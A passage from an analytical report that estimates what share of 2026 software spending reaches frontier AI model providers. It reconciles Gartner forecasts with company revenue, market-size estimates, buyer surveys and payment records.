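| Generative AI models | 28 | 51 |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | 26 | 35 |
| Application development platforms | 10 | 12 |
| Data | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 2,746 | 4,050 |

Infrastructure accounts for 59% of the 2027 total. In May, Gartner (2026) said this line covers rented AI computing capacity, servers, network equipment, processing chips and devices. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said technology companies and the largest cloud companies had driven most AI spending up to that point. Much of the $2.4 trillion is therefore money that sellers spend in the hope of future sales.

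The total also counts some hardware twice. Software Strategies Blog (2026), which draws on research that Gartner sells to clients, explains that the forecast covers the whole supply chain and includes both a chip and the server that contains it. If a cloud company buys a $300,000 server containing $200,000 of chips, the purchase could add $500,000 to the AI spending total.

Consumer devices also add to the total. A September 2025 version of the forecast, reproduced in GulfTech News' *Gartner Says Worldwide AI Spending Will Total $1.5 Trillion in 2025* (2025), put spending in 2026 at $393 billion for AI-capable smartphones and $144 billion for AI-capable PCs, together more than a quarter of the AI spending that version predicted for the year. Buying an AI-capable phone adds to this figure even if the owner never uses its AI features.

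The $4.05 trillion equals 55% of Gartner's forecast for all IT spending in 2027, but this doesn't mean AI takes 55% of IT budgets, because the IT forecast has no line for chips sold to server makers. Forrester, which counts only business spending on technology, expects a fifth of it to go to AI in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog.

Gartner raised its forecast for AI spending in 2027 from $3.34 trillion in January 2026 to $4.05 trillion in the autumn, but the increase is weak evidence of stronger demand from final customers. Between July and October, the forecast for infrastructure rose by $420 billion while the forecast for AI software fell by $8 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. Some of the increase is inflation. Memory prices more than doubled in the year to October, and Gibson reports that the higher cost spread to servers, storage and PCs.

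### The line for AI models

Gartner's forecast has a separate line for generative AI models, which should be the line closest to providers' revenue. The most widely repeated figure for it is a growth rate of 117%. Owen (2026) points out in *What Gartner's 2027 software forecast means for buyers* that this is the rate for 2026, although SaaStr, a publication for founders of software companies, put it next to Gartner's 2027 software forecast in a headline.

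The dollar amounts are small. In July Gartner (2026) estimated that buyers spent $11.4 billion on general-purpose "foundation" models in 2025 and would spend $23.4 billion in 2026. Spending on specialised models, such as those for a single industry, would rise from $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion. Total spending would therefore grow from $13.0 billion to $28.3 billion, an increase of 117%. Gartner expects the total to grow by 82% in 2027, to $51 billion.

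Gartner has lowered its dollar forecast since May, even though its growth forecast rose from 110% to 117%. The table, in billions of dollars, includes earlier figures from Gartner (2025) and Gartner (2026).

| Date of forecast | Models, 2025 | Models, 2026 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 81% |
| January 2026 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 83% |
| May 2026 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 110% |
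| July 2026 | 13.0 | 28.3 | 117% |

Between May and July, Gartner cut its estimate for 2025 by 16% and its forecast for 2026 by 13%. The growth rate for 2026 rose only because the 2025 estimate fell by a larger percentage. Gartner made these cuts just after a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

Neither year's figure matches the providers' accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI together booked $17.7 billion in 2025, more than the $13.0 billion Gartner counted for all model sellers worldwide. A difference in definition could explain the 2025 gap, because Gartner may count ChatGPT subscriptions in another category. Business customers did not supply half of OpenAI's revenue until the third quarter of 2026, so its business revenue in 2025 was below about $6.5 billion. Adding all of Anthropic's $4.6 billion gives at most about $11 billion, which fits within Gartner's figure and leaves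 some room for other sellers.

The same explanation fails for 2026. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If metered use stayed at the first half's share of about 80%, it brought in roughly $27 billion, nearly as much as Gartner's worldwide figure for the whole year.

Some of the missing money may be in Gartner's line for agents and assistants, introduced in July. Software Strategies Blog reports that consumer agents and agents working across several vendors' software account for less than $0.4 billion of Gartner's 2026 forecast. Assistants must therefore make up most of the line's $30 billion, and could include chatbot subscriptions. Models, agents and assistants together come to $58 billion, about $32 billion less than the roughly $90 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to book in 2026. The true shortfall is larger, because OpenAI excludes its partners' share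 from its revenue.

Resale could explain more of the gap between the providers' revenue and Gartner's forecast. Gartner's figures for AI models measure spending by end users, so when a business buys a coding tool, its payment probably counts as spending on AI software, and the toolmaker's payment to Anthropic is not counted again as spending on models. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Even if all five were resellers, excluding them would remove only $13 billion to $14 billion from Anthropic's likely revenue for the year. Excluding smaller resellers and OpenAI's advertising revenue would narrow the gap further, but Gartner's forecast is probably also too low.

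Gartner expects model revenue of $139 billion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog, but the latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI already add up to $131 billion.

The model line is therefore a poor substitute for company accounts, but the mismatch affects the software total less. Replacing Gartner's $58 billion for models, agents and assistants with the two providers' $90 billion would raise its 2026 software figure by about 2%.

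### More software or higher prices

Software spending can grow because customers buy more or because they pay more for what they already have. Gartner has warned about price increases for some time. In January 2025, it expected them to absorb "some or all of budget growth" among chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run companies' IT departments (Gartner, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Gartner sees 10% IT spending jump in 2025* (2025) reports that companies set aside little for such increases between 2016 and 2020 because they could usually negotiate them away. Since 2022, software companies have steadily raised the prices of their cloud products.

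Vertice, a company that tracks software prices, found that nearly 75% of subscription software vendors raised their prices in 2022 and 2023, and 55% did in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Gartner tech spending forecast tempered by price hikes* (2025). These figures don't measure the size of the increases.

Gartner has not published a split of software's growth between price and volume, but SaaStr reports that CIOs were setting aside 9% of their IT budgets for price increases on existing services. If software prices rose by 9% in 2026, the 15.2% growth in Gartner's October forecast would be 5.7% after adjusting for those increases (1.152 ÷ 1.09 = 1.057), and price would account for more than half of the growth.

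That result is only a rough guide, because the 9% is a share of the whole IT budget and may not hold for software in particular. It also reflects what CIOs planned for, which may differ from what vendors eventually charged. Lovelock told TechTarget that price increases often came with new features, such as a generative AI component. Customers get something for the extra money only if they use those features. In July 2025 Lovelock said CIOs were "being sold GenAI functionality, but not necessarily buying the functionality".

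Gartner's AI figures suggest that these features account for much of the growth. Five lines in its AI forecast look like software: AI software, agents and assistants, models and the two kinds of platform. Spending on these five is forecast to grow by $262 billion in 2027, from $552 billion to $814 billion, which is more than the $215 billion growth in all software spending. If the five lines belong entirely to the software category, spending on all other software would fall by about 5%, from $912 billion to $865 billion.

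Vendors may be adding AI to their older products, which would move existing spending from one label to another. This is a simpler explanation than customers dropping older products for AI ones, and Gartner's figure for chatbots embedded in business software supports it. Software Strategies Blog's account implies that the figure was about $200 billion in 2025, more than eleven times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. A figure that large is hard to explain unless it includes much of the price of the products that contain the chatbots.

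Rising prices make the software total less useful as a guide to how much revenue frontier providers could win. In an October 2025 survey of more than 300 CFOs and other finance leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 75% of CFOs planned to raise technology budgets for 2026, and nearly half planned increases of at least 10%. It gave the rising cost of subscription software as one reason. A company that spends its increase on renewing existing products has no more left for model access than before, unless it drops some of those products.

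### A check against sellers' accounts

Published accounts provide a partial check on Gartner's totals. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares, had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to FactSet data cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. This is nearly twice Gartner's $1.27 trillion for software in 2025, but the two figures only partly overlap.

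Much of the $2.4 trillion comes from hardware. Finboard's *Technology Revenue Ranking* lists annual revenue of $416 billion for Apple and $216 billion for Nvidia, which together would make up about a quarter of the total. The index leaves out foreign companies such as the German software company SAP. S&P also classifies Amazon and Google's parent company outside the technology sector, even though both sell cloud services.

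Software companies' own revenue is a better test. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion and Oracle $57.4 billion in their 2025 financial years, which ended in mid-2025. Finboard also lists $23.8 billion for Adobe, $9.6 billion for Workday and $7.2 billion for Autodesk. The five add up to $380 billion, or 30% of Gartner's software total for 2025. Their real share is lower, because Microsoft's revenue includes rented computing capacity, games and advertising.

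At least 70% of software spending must therefore go to other companies. This is plausible for a market with many specialised products, but Gartner's total then depends heavily on smaller and privately owned sellers, whose sales are the hardest to verify. The largest companies' accounts are consistent with the estimate but do not confirm it.

S&P Global (2026) follows 58 companies whose revenue is exposed to AI and expects that revenue to reach $1.35 trillion in 2026, up from $468 billion in 2023. This is about half of Gartner's $2.75 trillion estimate of AI spending for the year. Gartner covers far more sellers and includes consumer devices, so both estimates could be reasonable.

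Anthropic's revenue of $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 was about one and a half times the Adobe figure and about 60% of Oracle's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to have combined revenue of roughly $90 billion in 2026, about a third of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year.

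## Independent estimates: the share that goes to frontier models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17.7 billion. Gartner's latest estimate of that year's software spending is $1,271 billion, so the two companies received about 1.4% of it. Adding roughly $1,490 billion of IT services to the spending total lowers the share to 0.6%.

The usual revenue figure for August 2026 is the $105 billion run rate that You and Bye estimated for Epoch AI. It equals 7.2% of the software spending Gartner then expected for 2026, and 3.5% of software and IT services combined. The latest run rates, $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, bring the total to $131 billion.

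| Revenue of the two providers | Amount | Share of software | Share of software and IT services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked in 2025 | $17.7 billion | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Run rate, August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Likely to be booked in 2026 | about $90 billion | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Latest run rates | $131 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |

The last row compares a pace from late in the year with spending for the whole year. Using the pace of software spending in December instead lowers the figure from 8.9% to 8.4%.

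OpenAI's $50 billion is the least certain number in the calculation because part of it is a forecast. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. TickerTrends (2026), an outside tracker, gave a higher estimate of $56.25 billion on 25 November in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*. That figure would raise the two providers' share of software spending from 8.9% to 9.4%. TickerTrends sells its tracking data and published no method with the estimate. Its figures do support a quick rise followed by a plateau, with growth of 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November.

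### How quickly the share has grown

You and Bye's series for the two companies starts at $2.1 billion at the beginning of 2024, or 0.2% of that year's software spending. By the beginning of 2026 it had reached $30 billion, or 2%. The table extends their series with the latest run rates and shows each period's growth as an annual rate.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth at an annual pace |
|---|---|---|
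| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times |
| The next three months | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4 times |

Both companies grew by about 25% in the last of these periods. You and Bye had already suspected a slowdown within 2026, because the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. They warned against taking such calculations literally, since the dates and amounts are uncertain. Epoch AI gathers them from company statements and press reports, grades each data point "Confident" or "Likely", and advises readers not to treat any single one as completely reliable.

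Gil noted in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* that each company's rumoured run rate of about $30 billion was 0.1% of US GDP. He estimated that total AI revenue would be running at about 1% of GDP if both companies reached $100 billion by the end of 2026. Their combined run rate is now 0.4% of the $30 trillion he used for GDP, well above the 0.2% he started from but short of the pace he had in mind.

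### Correcting the figure one step at a time

The corrections below begin with the latest run rates and hold software spending at Gartner's October forecast of $1,464 billion.

Using full-year revenue instead of the run rate lowers the figure from $131 billion to about $90 billion. The run rate is based on sales at the end of a year in which Anthropic's monthly sales rose roughly ninefold, so it is a poor measure of what customers paid in the spring.

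The next step is to convert revenue from gross to net. Cloud companies keep about 16% of the Anthropic sales that pass through them, and deducting their share removes about $4 billion. OpenAI already deducts its partners' share, so its revenue stays the same.

For a comparison with what buyers pay, the adjustment should instead add the partners' share back to OpenAI's revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that OpenAI books about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through a cloud partner. This would explain the $20 billion gap between the two run rates reported for OpenAI in September. If that gap is the partners' 80% share, customers spend $25 billion a year through them, and OpenAI books $5 billion of it. The remaining $45 billion of its run rate would come from direct sales. Adding back the partners' share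 in the same proportion would raise OpenAI's 2026 revenue by about $14 billion. The two companies' combined revenue would then be $104 billion, or 7.1% of software spending.

Excluding consumer revenue makes a larger difference. Businesses supplied a little under half of OpenAI's revenue early in the year and a little over half from the third quarter, so consumers and advertisers probably account for about $18 billion of the year's total. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use by businesses. Treating the rest as consumer spending removes another $11 billion, which is somewhat too much because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff.

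This step is right only if Gartner's software total contains few purchases by individuals, which its published tables do not settle.

Some of the remaining revenue comes from companies that resell model access inside their own software. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, or $14 billion for the year, though some of them may not be resellers. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties. The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026) relays reporting that Amazon uses Anthropic's models internally and in products such as Alexa for Shopping. Smaller toolmakers would add to the resale total. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so the calculation assumes that a quarter of its business revenue, or $4 billion, is resale.

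Subtracting resale leaves what businesses pay the two providers directly. The subtraction isn't needed to measure how much software spending reaches them, because that spending includes toolmakers' payments.

The last correction adds the other providers. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, a comparison of published market estimates, Dubach (2026) gives $10 billion to $15 billion a year as a plausible range for Google Cloud's AI revenue as of the spring. He bases this range on estimated revenue of $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year earlier and growth of about 800%, which would give $13.5 billion to $18 billion, so the range is cautious. Chinese companies add $9 billion to $12.5 billion. The lower figure assumes they earn a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, and the higher one is Dubach's estimate for ten of them. Every other dedicated model developer had a run rate below $1 billion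 in You and Bye's latest data. Together these providers add about $25 billion.

| Cumulative correction | Revenue | Share of software | Share of software and IT services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest run rates | $131 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Full-year revenue instead | $90 billion | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Cloud companies' cut deducted | $86 billion | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumers and advertisers removed | $57 billion | 3.9% | 1.9% |
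| Resale removed | $39 billion | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Google and others added | $64 billion | 4.4% | 2.1% |

The choice of time period affects the share most. Using full-year revenue lowers it by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for excluding consumer revenue and 0.3 points for deducting the cloud companies' cut. The time-period correction is also the only one that shrinks when growth slows. If the two companies' revenue stayed at its latest pace, they would book $131 billion in 2027, or 7.8% of the software spending Gartner expects that year.

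The best measure of the share of 2026 software spending that reaches frontier providers is gross revenue from businesses, including resale and the other providers. Anthropic would contribute about $44 billion, OpenAI $31 billion and the others $25 billion, for a total of $100 billion, or 6.8%. Other choices give shares from 2.7% (the two leaders' direct net sales to businesses) to 8.8% (all providers' gross revenue, including consumers). The simple full-year figure of 6.1% is close to the best measure largely because it includes consumer revenue, which offsets its omission of Google and most of what OpenAI's partners collect.

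### The share of growth

Gartner expects software spending to rise by $193 billion in 2026, from $1,271 billion to $1,464 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to add about $72 billion of revenue, going from $17.7 billion to $90 billion. That increase would equal 37% of the growth in software spending, while their total 2026 revenue would equal about 6% of all software spending.

Taken literally, this means that spending on the rest of the software category grew by 9.6% instead of 15.2%. That is close to the 9% of IT budgets that chief information officers had set aside for price increases on existing services, so the volume of older software would have grown very little.

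The literal reading requires all $72 billion to fall within Gartner's total, and some of it probably does not. If consumer subscriptions and advertising are outside that total, the added revenue from businesses is about $50 billion, or 26% of the growth. Gartner's forecast may also have omitted part of the business revenue, since its line for AI models rises by only $15 billion in 2026. In the extreme case where it omitted all of the providers' other $57 billion, software spending actually grew by $250 billion, and the providers account for 29% of that. In all these cases, the share is between a quarter and just over a third.

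Even if the definitions matched perfectly, this would not be a share in the ordinary sense, because growth in a total is the increases minus the decreases. If customers cancel $50 billion of older software and spend the money on model access, the providers gain $50 billion but total software spending does not grow. In a year when the rest of the industry shrank, the providers could in principle account for more than 100% of growth. Money can also come from outside the category, such as from budgets for contractors or staff.

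Anthropic's accounts show that most of its growth came from companies that were already customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much as they had then. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue rose 12.3 times over the same year. If the company measures retention over a similar period, those customers now supply almost three quarters of its revenue. Few businesses could have planned for a ninefold increase when they set their 2026 software budgets, though the accounts do not show which budgets paid for it.

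### Rank among software companies

In 2025 Anthropic had less revenue than Autodesk, which makes design software. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will likely be close to Oracle's for the year to mid-2025.

| Company | Annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to mid-2025 | $281.7 billion |
| Oracle, year to mid-2025 | $57.4 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 estimate | $53 billion to $56 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 estimate | $34 billion to $36 billion |
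| Adobe | $23.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion |
| Workday | $9.6 billion |
| Autodesk | $7.2 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion |

The table omits SAP and Salesforce, which are both larger than Adobe and would rank near OpenAI. The established companies' figures are also older than the providers' estimates, which makes the providers look slightly larger by comparison. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, more than Oracle's total in the table.

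A ranking by AI revenue alone would put Microsoft ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026. Dubach cites an AI run rate of $37 billion that Microsoft gave early that year, when OpenAI's was about $25 billion and Anthropic's $19 billion. Microsoft's figure includes the Copilot assistants and about $11 billion from selling OpenAI's models to cloud customers. Much of what Microsoft sold therefore depended on models that OpenAI had trained.

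Other established software companies earn little from AI products sold under separate names. Dubach finds annual revenue of about $0.8 billion for Salesforce's Agentforce, $0.4 billion for Workday's AI products and $0.25 billion for Adobe's Firefly image generator, which is about 1% of Adobe's revenue. These figures exclude revenue from AI features included in the price of older products, which outsiders cannot reliably separate.

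### Exponential View's count of the whole market

In June 2026, Exponential View, a research group led by the analyst Azeem Azhar, tried to measure all customer spending on generative AI, not just the revenue of two providers. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, lists the team as Azhar, William Gildea, Hannah Petrovic, Nathan Warren and Marija Gavrilov. They examined more than 1,000 companies and found revenue of $110 billion over the previous twelve months and a run rate of $175 billion.

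Azhar explained the method in an interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. The team first estimated each company's revenue from the bottom up, using press reports where they seemed well sourced. It then worked out how much of that revenue each company passed on to others, such as what Anthropic pays Google and Amazon to host its models.

Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* estimates that of each $100 a customer pays for Cursor, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, which pay about $30 of it to a cloud company. Exponential View counts the $100 once, rather than adding the three firms' revenues to get $190.

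The $175 billion run rate is 1.59 times the $110 billion twelve-month total. Revenue that triples steadily over a year would give a ratio of 1.57, so the market seems to have roughly tripled. The run rate equals 12% of Gartner's software forecast for 2026. The twelve-month total is a fairer numerator, and it equals about 8% of software spending between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Both percentages include revenue from consumers and from cloud services that Gartner counts outside software.

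Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have received about half of this market's run rate. Anthropic's run rate was probably around $56 billion at the end of June, midway between its May and July levels. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion including its partners' share. That implies about $41 billion at the start of July, or $29 billion net of the partners' share. Together, the two companies' run rates come to $85 billion, or 49% of the market's $175 billion. Over the full twelve months they booked about $40 billion, or 37% of the market's $110 billion, which suggests they were growing faster than the other sellers.

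The rest of the market consists of the revenue that application makers keep, Google's and Microsoft's own sales, the share that OpenAI's partners collect, and the sales of many small companies. Exponential View had its weakest sources for this part. Private companies rarely publish what they pay for model access, so the team had to reconstruct their accounts. An error in those payments would only shift money between layers, but an error in a toolmaker's sales would change the total.

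The AI Daily Brief gives another comparison from the same study, in which AI revenue equals 0.42% of US GDP and the whole IT sector equals 9.4%. The ratio is about 4.5%, lower than the shares of software spending because the IT sector is much broader than software. It is only a rough check on the order of magnitude because it divides sales by a sector's value added, which are different quantities.

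### Dubach's reconciliation: from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion

Published estimates of the AI market in 2025 differ by a factor of 40. Dubach compared four of them and tried to explain the gaps by what each estimate includes. He also calculated a stricter figure that uses only revenue companies disclosed in regulatory filings or on earnings calls. The last column below compares each amount with Gartner's figure of $1,271 billion for software spending in 2025.

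| Estimate | Amount | What it measures | Relative to software spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | US businesses' spending on generative AI products | 2.9% |
| Dubach's strict total | $63.2 billion | AI revenue disclosed in filings or on earnings calls, without overlaps | 5.0% |
| Dubach's full total | $123 billion | AI revenue from all sources, including press reports, without overlaps | 9.7% |
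| IDC | $307 billion | Businesses' spending on AI software, services and some hardware | 24% |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All AI-related spending, including phones, servers and chips | 116% |

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Dubach explains that the figure comes from a survey of 495 people who decide on AI purchases at American businesses, checked against sellers' disclosures. The $37 billion consists of $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for access to models, and $5.5 billion for training and supporting infrastructure. Menlo leaves out chips, models that customers run through the large clouds, and AI features in existing software.

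Menlo also wrote that the $19 billion for applications was more than 6% of the software market. This implies a market of at most about $317 billion, a quarter of Gartner's total. The same $19 billion is 1.5% of Gartner's total. Menlo's 6% is not comparable with the two providers' 6.1% for 2026, because the two percentages cover different products and years and are measured against markets of very different sizes.

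Dubach's full total is the estimate closest in kind to Exponential View's. He collected figures for 68 companies, graded each by the quality of its source and removed revenue that appeared in more than one company's accounts. The largest overlap was in AI chips, which Nvidia and its rivals sold at a pace of about $254 billion a year, mostly to cloud companies and server makers whose own sales already cover the cost. He also removed the components that server makers resell and overlaps between cloud companies and model providers. The remaining $123 billion is mainly $52.5 billion for cloud companies, $39.6 billion for model providers and $21.2 billion for applications.

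IDC's $307 billion figure for 2025 covers businesses worldwide and includes older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict sales or detect fraud. Generative AI made up about 17% of the AI spending IDC counted in 2024. The same share of the 2025 figure would be $52 billion, and the true amount was probably higher because the share was rising. The $52 billion is much closer than the full $307 billion to Menlo's $37 billion, which covers only the United States.

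Gartner's figure is larger than all software spending because, like its later AI forecasts, it consists mostly of hardware. Generative AI models make up less than 1% of it.

Dubach connects the estimates with a series of subtractions. He starts with Gartner's $1,478 billion and subtracts $389 billion for devices, $282 billion for services, $268 billion for servers and $232 billion for other software and hardware, which gives IDC's $307 billion. He then subtracts $184 billion for resellers' margins, consulting and other spending that never reaches the AI companies he counted, which gives his own figure of $123 billion. Removing figures with weaker sources leaves $72.5 billion, and excluding server makers and the cloud company CoreWeave leaves $63.2 billion. Subtracting $26 billion for foreign customers, older AI and consumers gives Menlo's $37 billion.

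The steps explain the differences in scope well, but their exact sizes are less reliable. The first step subtracts all $282 billion of Gartner's services, although services make up about 24% of IDC's figure. Elsewhere in the paper, Dubach puts the services to be removed at about $200 billion, which would leave $389 billion instead of $307 billion. The $232 billion for "other" spending seems to be the amount needed to make the result match IDC's figure.

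Menlo's $37 billion is also not a subset of the $63.2 billion. Dubach's strict total excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had published accounts as of May 2026, whereas a third of Menlo's figure is spending on models like theirs. Most of the strict total comes from Microsoft and Amazon, and Menlo leaves out their sales of models through the cloud. Dubach concedes that the final match is partly a coincidence.

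Timing also distorts his full total. He labels it an estimate for 2025 but uses run rates from early 2026 for the fastest-growing companies, including $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. Together, the two booked $17.7 billion in 2025, and replacing their run rates with that figure would lower his total from $123 billion to about $97 billion.

A smaller error in the other direction makes Dubach's total too low. To avoid double counting, he subtracts $11 billion of OpenAI model sales from Microsoft's revenue, assuming that OpenAI's revenue includes the same amount. If OpenAI records only 20% of those sales as revenue, as Futurum Group reports, the overlap is about $2 billion and he subtracts $9 billion too much.

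Anthropic's prospectus has since changed the strict total more than either correction. When Dubach wrote, the best source for the company's revenue was a remark by its chief executive at a conference. The prospectus provides quarterly accounts, which show third-quarter revenue at an annual rate of $68 billion. Adding that to the $63.2 billion and subtracting the $7 billion that Dubach estimated as the overlap between Anthropic and the cloud companies gives about $124 billion. The overlap is probably larger by now, but the filing has still roughly doubled the AI revenue that an investor can trace to formal disclosures.

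## Surveys, payment records and prices: how buyers divide their spending

Surveys and payment records measure provider revenue from the buyers' side. They can include Google and other sellers that don't publish comparable accounts, and they show how readily customers switch providers. But each covers only some buyers, and the two best-known surveys come from venture capital firms that own shares in companies they rank.

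### Market shares and the concentration index

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model access that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All four authors work at Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. Menlo asked the 495 decision-makers it surveyed what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, then weighted the answers by the size of each business or application. The spending shares are therefore approximations based on usage.

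The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), reports a majority share for Anthropic. The table also includes Menlo's 2023 figures and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the three named providers.

| Provider | 2023 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 31% | 12% | 5% |
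| Index, three providers only | 2,693 | 2,770 | 4,067 |

Smaller sellers add little to the index in the last two columns. Four sellers with 3% each would raise the 2025 figure to about 2,800, and the remaining 5% in 2026 can add at most 25 points. The index was well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration on all three dates, although the leader changed. A merger between sellers with 30% and 20% of a market would raise the index by about as much as it has risen since 2025.

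The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for the new edition in September 2026 (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is only about 2% of the $177 billion a year that Menlo estimates businesses worldwide were paying for AI by September.

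Menlo's estimates nevertheless fit the providers' accounts. Menlo calculates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received $122.7 billion of the $177 billion, including what businesses paid for the providers' own apps. Anthropic's run rate in September was around $70 billion. About half of OpenAI's $50 billion came from business customers, and adding back its partners' share raises that half to roughly $45 billion. With $10 billion to $15 billion for Google, the total is $125 billion to $130 billion. This is weak confirmation because Menlo has checked its estimates against published revenue figures, possibly including these.

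In May 2026 The Information found that two companies earned 89% of the combined revenue of 34 AI start-ups. The two must be OpenAI and Anthropic, since no other start-up was close to them in size. The sample left out Google and Microsoft, which sell a lot of AI but are not start-ups.

Dubach's figures for spring 2026 show roughly how much this exclusion matters. OpenAI's run rate of $25 billion and Anthropic's of $19 billion add up to $44 billion. If that was 89% of the total, the 34 start-ups earned about $49 billion. Adding Google Cloud's AI products (about $12.5 billion) and Microsoft's ($26 billion, excluding the OpenAI models it resells) would raise the total to $88 billion and lower OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share to 50%. The concentration index would fall from about 4,000 to about 2,350, which is still high.

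### Surveys that rank the providers differently

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share of the companies' spending on models at about 56% (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The firm published the survey in January 2026, less than two months after Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 27%.

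Each firm's survey favoured a company the firm had invested in, but the samples also differed. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz surveyed companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and left out AI coding start-ups such as Cursor, which include some of Anthropic's heaviest users. Menlo included start-ups' applications and estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market. Andreessen Horowitz's sample was also not random. A vendor chose the executives from its own database, and the firm warns in its disclosures that they may come from companies unusually advanced in AI.

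These executives did not foresee how quickly the market would change. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, they expected their companies' average spending on models to rise by about 65%, to $11.6 million. They expected OpenAI to have 53% of spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, but within months Anthropic's total revenue had overtaken OpenAI's.

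Three other sources also rank Anthropic low or leave it out of the top two. Langfuse (2025), which makes a tool for monitoring AI applications, counted model use at more than 20,000 organisations, but its records omit people who use models through apps such as Claude or ChatGPT. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) covers 162 businesses that named their main platform for building agents. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), Google came first, with 68% of businesses using "Google Cloud or Gemini" in production. That category could include a business that runs Claude on Google's cloud.

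| Source | What it measures | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Use in customers' own applications | September 2025 | 55% | 7% | 13% |
| Tully and colleagues | Estimated spending on model access | November 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues | Large companies' spending on models | January 2026 | 56% | not given | not given |
| Marshall | Main platform for building agents | August 2026 | 33% | 11% | 24% |
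| VentureBeat | Businesses using it in production | September 2026 | 41% | not given | 68% |
| Menlo Ventures | Estimated spending on model access | September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

A company can build its customer service agent on OpenAI's platform and still spend far more on Claude for its programmers. That company would count for OpenAI in Marshall's figures and mostly for Anthropic in Menlo's, which measure spending. Spending is the relevant measure for provider revenue, and Menlo's ratio of Anthropic to OpenAI, 55 to 31, is close to the ratio of their third-quarter revenues, $17 billion to $10 billion.

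### What American businesses pay

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or choose to tell a pollster. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays invoices for its customers, publishes a monthly index of their AI purchases. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 American businesses.

Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. By October, the shares had risen to 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

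| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
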